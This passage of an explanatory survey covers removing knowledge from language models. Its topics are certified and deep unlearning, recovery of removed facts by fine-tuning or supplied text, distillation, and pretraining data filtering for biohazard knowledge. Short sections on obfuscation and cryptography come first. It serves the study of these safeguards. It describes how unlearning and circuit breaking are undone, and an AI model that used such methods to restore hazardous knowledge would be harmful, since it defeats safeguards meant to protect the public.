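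Anthropic reported a more serious result for structured versions in November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of them in quasi-polynomial time, which is below 2^(n^c) for every c above zero. Subexponential security therefore fails for those versions against readers with large quantum computers. Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured version, which Wichs and Zirdelis use.

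### Practical sizes and P versus NP

Asymptotic results don't show which key lengths are safe today. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. It told organizations to look for several older methods in their systems, including cryptography based on bilinear maps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified larger curves.

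The published algorithms don't explain such a break. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, 菅野 worked through a later discrete-logarithm algorithm for one standard 256-bit curve and found that one of its steps alone would take far more work than the usual attack. If a faster method exists, holders may only need larger curves, but the constructions themselves would fail if discrete logarithms on these curves took only polynomial time. A large quantum computer could achieve that with Shor's 1994 algorithm, so obfuscation built on bilinear maps never protected a secret from readers who might one day have such a machine.

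Few secrets currently depend on obfuscation. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026), the most conservative obfuscation protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster but still impractical, and it relies on less-tested assumptions.

P versus NP remains open, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) noted after the refutation. If someone proved that P equals NP and gave a practical algorithm, readers could break every short-key cipher and find every secret trigger. But holders could efficiently compute the alphabetically first program for a given function, which hides everything about the original code except what it does. Defenders could find a short program that fits their billion examples, and so catch the altered functions that only an unlimited defender can catch today.

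## Can knowledge be removed from a language model for every later user?

The weights of a language model are a release Z computed from a source X, the training text. Suppose the text contains a patient's diagnosis A, which appears in only one record and cannot be inferred from the rest. If the developer deletes that record before training, the weights are independent of A. By the data processing inequality, no prompt, probe or further training can then recover the diagnosis unless the user brings in information about it from elsewhere.

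The theorems apply here because the diagnosis is random to everyone who doesn't already know it. Much of the knowledge that developers want to remove isn't random in this sense, because anyone can look it up in published papers and textbooks.

The fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero. Its mutual information with any model is therefore also zero, even if the model outputs the fact. If a user has an encyclopedia W that contains A, then I(Z;A|W) is also zero for every model Z.

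Such a user may still want the model, because it can find, explain and combine published facts faster than the user could alone. A developer can't make these facts secret, but can try to ensure that getting them out of the model takes more text, computing time or expertise. That goal is closer to limiting usable information than to independence.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the same example to define removal for public facts. They ask whether the weights after unlearning would be predictably different if the correct year had been 1949. If not, I(Z;A) = 0 and the removal is complete. The definition covers only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as the choice between 1948 and 1949. It concerns only what the weights contain, so a model can meet it even if the answer is widely published.

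### Queries, internal states and weights

Users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers. Some researchers can also read the internal states that the network computes on the way to an answer, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. The network computes both its answers and its internal states from the weights, so

I(answers;A) ≤ I(weights;A),

and the same holds for the internal states. A proof that the weights are independent of A therefore covers every kind of user. A test of the answers covers only users who can do nothing but ask.

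*K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the input, internal states or output while the model runs. These methods preserve the model's general ability but may leave the underlying representation intact, and a user who holds the weights can run the model without them. Filters outside the model have limits even when a company controls all access. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) shows that a proof of linear guardedness covers a model's current representation, not what the model can compute after someone edits it, so the guarantee does not extend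 to models with open weights.

### Certified unlearning

Research on unlearning began with privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's data after training a model on it. The standard is a model retrained from scratch without that data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, distinguish exact unlearning, which must produce the same weights as retraining, from approximate unlearning, which only has to come close in probability.

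Certified unlearning comes with a proof of how close. A common form borrows the inequality of differential privacy. For every set S of possible weights,

e^(−ε) · P(retrained weights in S) ≤ P(unlearned weights in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained weights in S).

Suppose the deleted record contained a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and the remaining text gives no information about it. Retraining on that text produces the same distribution of weights whether the fact is yes or no. Either way, the distribution of the unlearned weights is within a factor of e^ε of the retrained one, so seeing the unlearned weights changes the odds by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The cap on guesses under local privacy therefore applies with 2ε in place of ε. At ε = 0.1, no reader can guess the fact correctly more than 55% of the time.

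This guarantee holds even against readers who have all the remaining text, retrain the weights and have unlimited computing power. It doesn't hold against someone who kept a copy of the original model, which is a serious gap for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The certificate also does not protect facts that the remaining text reveals. If a newspaper article in that text reports the patient's diagnosis, a model retrained without the medical record can still learn it. An unlearned model that states the diagnosis to anyone who asks can then meet the standard exactly, with ε = 0. The same is true if the diagnosis can be inferred from other facts in the remaining text, such as the patient's prescriptions. Like differential privacy, certified unlearning limits only the effect of particular records.

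Unlearning is also hard to certify in language models. Lee and colleagues call exact unlearning impractical for them because of their size and because the training loss is not convex. Developers who want to remove an ability, such as expertise in weapons, usually have a set of examples of what the model should forget, but these need not match any particular part of the training text. "Retrained without the data" then has no definite meaning until someone decides which documents the model learned the ability from.

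### Facts that follow from other facts

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) measured how often a removed fact can still be deduced. In one example, the target is that Camila Flores has a child named Wyatt Ross. A model can lose that fact and still hold two others, that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and that he is Camila's husband. Anyone who gets both facts from the model can deduce the target.

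One study calls a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts under a stated list of rules. Its test used 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and 48 rules, such as that a husband's child is also his wife's. The study fine-tuned four language models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods.

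A minimal set is a smallest set of facts whose removal blocks every deduction of the target, and a target usually has several. Recall is the highest share of any one minimal set that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model kept. No method reached 80% on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the target. When recall reached 80% on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the model kept 77% of the other facts.

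A recall of 0.8 falls short of deep unlearning, which requires a recall of 1. If a method has removed only eight facts from a minimal set of ten, and has not completely removed any other minimal set, at least one deduction still works. These figures therefore understate the drawbacks of deep unlearning.

The loss of other facts comes mainly from the unlearning methods. Blocking every deduction of a single target fact can require removing more than ten facts. Ten facts are 1.4% of the 700 in the data, whereas gradient ascent removed about 160. Measured in bits, the minimum loss is even smaller, because a release that perfectly hides the target fact A could keep H(X|A) bits of the collection X and lose only the information in A.

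Later work applied the same idea to facts that models learned in ordinary training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a test that extracts related facts from a model, including those it holds with little confidence, and asks a second language model to infer the target fact from them. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) went on to choose which supporting facts to remove. They used relationships between characters in the Harry Potter novels, which two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, could already answer questions about.

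Their method first searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. It then solves a minimum-cut problem, which finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain it found, where a fact costs more the more confidently the model holds it. They compared this with removing the target alone and with removing every fact in the chains. The table gives results for one unlearning method, a form of preference training that also rehearses facts worth keeping:

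| Model | Facts removed | Chains weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen | Every supporting fact | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| Qwen | Minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma | Target only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma | Every supporting fact | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| Gemma | Minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

A chain scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, it scores the fraction by which the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has fallen. Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 90% for Qwen and 81% for Gemma.

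On Qwen, removing the minimum cut achieves most of the effect of removing every supporting fact, with much less damage to nearby facts. The results on Gemma are weaker. A score of 0.58 leaves many chains usable, and one chain is enough for a deduction. The search also missed some chains, keeping 1,376 on Gemma compared with 2,794 that the researchers found from a reference graph of the novels. Results also got worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

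All these scores come from multiple-choice questions. They are evidence about users who can only query the model, but a user who can retrain it may recover much more of the removed knowledge.

### Retraining brings most facts back

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge even when users can retrain the model. They collected facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The first set carries almost no information about the second, so if the model gets the test facts right, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

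They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on unwanted text. They limited each method's strength so that accuracy on other tasks fell by at most 5%. On facts from the original training, the unlearned models, once fine-tuned, reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model fine-tuned the same way. Fine-tuning still recovered most of the years when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other tasks dropped to 25%.

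The 88% slightly overstates the recovery. The questions had four options, so a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% or more on this scale by guessing.

Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had taught the model themselves by fine-tuning it on random birthdays for invented people. Two of the three methods kept recovery of the birthdays below 35%, which may be close to complete removal, but RMU failed again. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and so is easier to reverse. If they are right, Wu and colleagues' invented families were an easy case, and deep unlearning of facts from pretraining would be even harder.

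Like a probe, this test can prove that information remains but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the rest.

Image generators show how much the result depends on the test. Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, compared methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of attempts that still produced it, first without any attempt at recovery and then under three published recovery tests:

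| Method | No recovery attempt | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 74.7% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| UCE | 20.0% | 70.5% | 35.8% | 70.5% |
| MACE | 6.3% | 41.9% | 5.3% | 66.3% |
| BARRIER | 3.2% | 37.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% |

Of these methods, only AdvUnlearn and STEREO include attacks in their training. AdvUnlearn looks almost perfect on the first two tests but fails the third two-thirds of the time. STEREO passes all three, but the table can't show how it would do on other tests.

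BARRIER's mathematical guarantee concerns the knowledge that the model should keep. It bounds how far unlearning can change a protected layer's response to other inputs. Miksa and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their guarantees do not assess whether the concept is gone.

### Training a new model on the old one's answers

Lee and colleagues asked whether unlearning would last if it made a model answer exactly as though it had never learned the material. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone to show how the first should behave once the Korean was removed. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one in both languages until their outputs were nearly identical.

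The bilingual model stopped matching the English-only model when both were trained on Korean, because it learned the language much faster. A new network that started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore give the same answers while their weights contain different information.

The data processing inequality suggests why a fresh start helps. The new network, or student, sees the old weights only through their outputs, which gives the chain

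A → old weights → outputs → new weights,

and so I(new weights;A) ≤ I(outputs;A). If unlearning has removed a fact from the outputs, the student can't get it from the old weights. The bound has a gap in practice, because the student also reads the text on which the old model produces its outputs. Lee and colleagues used unlabeled training text that still included the unwanted material. The student learned to copy the old model's predictions and not the text itself, but the text is a second route by which a fact could reach it.

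The main experiments applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then trained a student model to copy it, a step known as distillation. The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less. They make a copy of the unlearned model, shrink its weights, add random noise, and distill the unlearned model into this damaged copy only until the copy performs well again. More damage makes the removal more lasting but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, this method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered text while using 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text. The bound above doesn't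 cover this method, because part of the old weights remains in the copy.

Those results come from small models on artificial tasks. The method also slowed relearning when it was used to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. But it lowered the average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair phase, which used 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

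### Leaving the text out of training

Instead of removing knowledge from a trained model, a developer can filter the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

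The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, about 8% of the total. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training.

The questions needed filtering as well. Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time, so the researchers kept 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at chance on it.

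O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training method that scrambles a model's internal response to unwanted text, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

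Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, so filtering gave no protection against users who supplied the text themselves. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and supplied text. The abstract acts as side information, like W in the XOR example. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can search for the text could also read it without the model.

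The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect good text to be the main constraint, since the public benchmark and its documents reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. That is a reasonable guess about today's costs, but it would no longer hold if someone published a suitable collection, because every later user could use it.

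### Slow relearning and missing information

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues against using slow relearning as a measure of how little information a model contains. The paper treats the safe and harmful text as independent samples. Weights trained only on the safe sample are then independent of the harmful one, which follows from one application of the data processing inequality.

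The theorem has two limits. A model can be independent of a particular sample of harmful text and still know the subject, because safe text can teach much of what the harmful task requires. The theorem also doesn't restrict how fast the model learns later. The paper reports that two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function can relearn at different speeds, and that this difference was enough to reverse which of a filtered and an unfiltered model learned faster. Missing information alone therefore may not explain the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found.

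*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides evidence that how quickly a model relearns removed knowledge can be a poor guide to how much information its weights hold about it. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data and also, at intervals during training, used gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting that text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. But the suppressed model's weights can depend on the medical text used for gradient ascent, whereas the filtered model was never trained on that text. The suppressed model could therefore have higher mutual information with the medical text, even though it is much harder to retrain.

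For public knowledge, the amount of retraining needed to restore it is the more relevant measure, but this varies a lot between experiments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also removed medical knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. Removing individual tokens from documents raised the ratio to 13. The ratio for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report, though they used different text, rival methods and measures of success.

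The study also found that recovery takes a smaller share of the original training computation as models grow. This share fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage increased with size. Nobody has shown how either trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and those for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. The paper leaves open whether findings from language models apply to biological models.

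### The cost to related knowledge

Removal does the most damage to knowledge close to the target. In Wu and colleagues' gradient ascent experiments on the two larger models, over 80% of the biographical facts survived, but only about 60% of the family relationships, which resemble the targets, did. In the experiments on the Harry Potter novels, removing every supporting fact from Gemma changed the answers to 80% of questions about nearby facts, while the MMLU score fell by just over one point. A developer who checks only a broad benchmark would miss most of this damage.

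The same kind of check suggests that filtering does little damage to a model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology, and they tested high-school and college biology separately. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because those subjects overlap too much with questions about hazards. Filtering is more likely to weaken a model in these subjects than in other benign ones, so we don't know how much less useful the model would be to a virology student. In the last phase of training, the keyword list removed 9.4% of documents, and the version that added a classifier removed 5.0%. Nearly half of what the keywords caught was therefore text the classifier labeled harmless.

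Better filters can reduce that waste, but they can't separate uses that depend on the same fact. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same answer, a model that can give it to the researcher also contains what the attacker needs. Anything that can be inferred from that answer is fundamental leakage.

A company that keeps its weights private can decide which users get access to sensitive knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for users it trusts. This would work because the filtered model can use text that was not in its training data, an ability that is a weakness when anyone can supply the text. If the weights are open, the developer can't control who connects the model to such a database.
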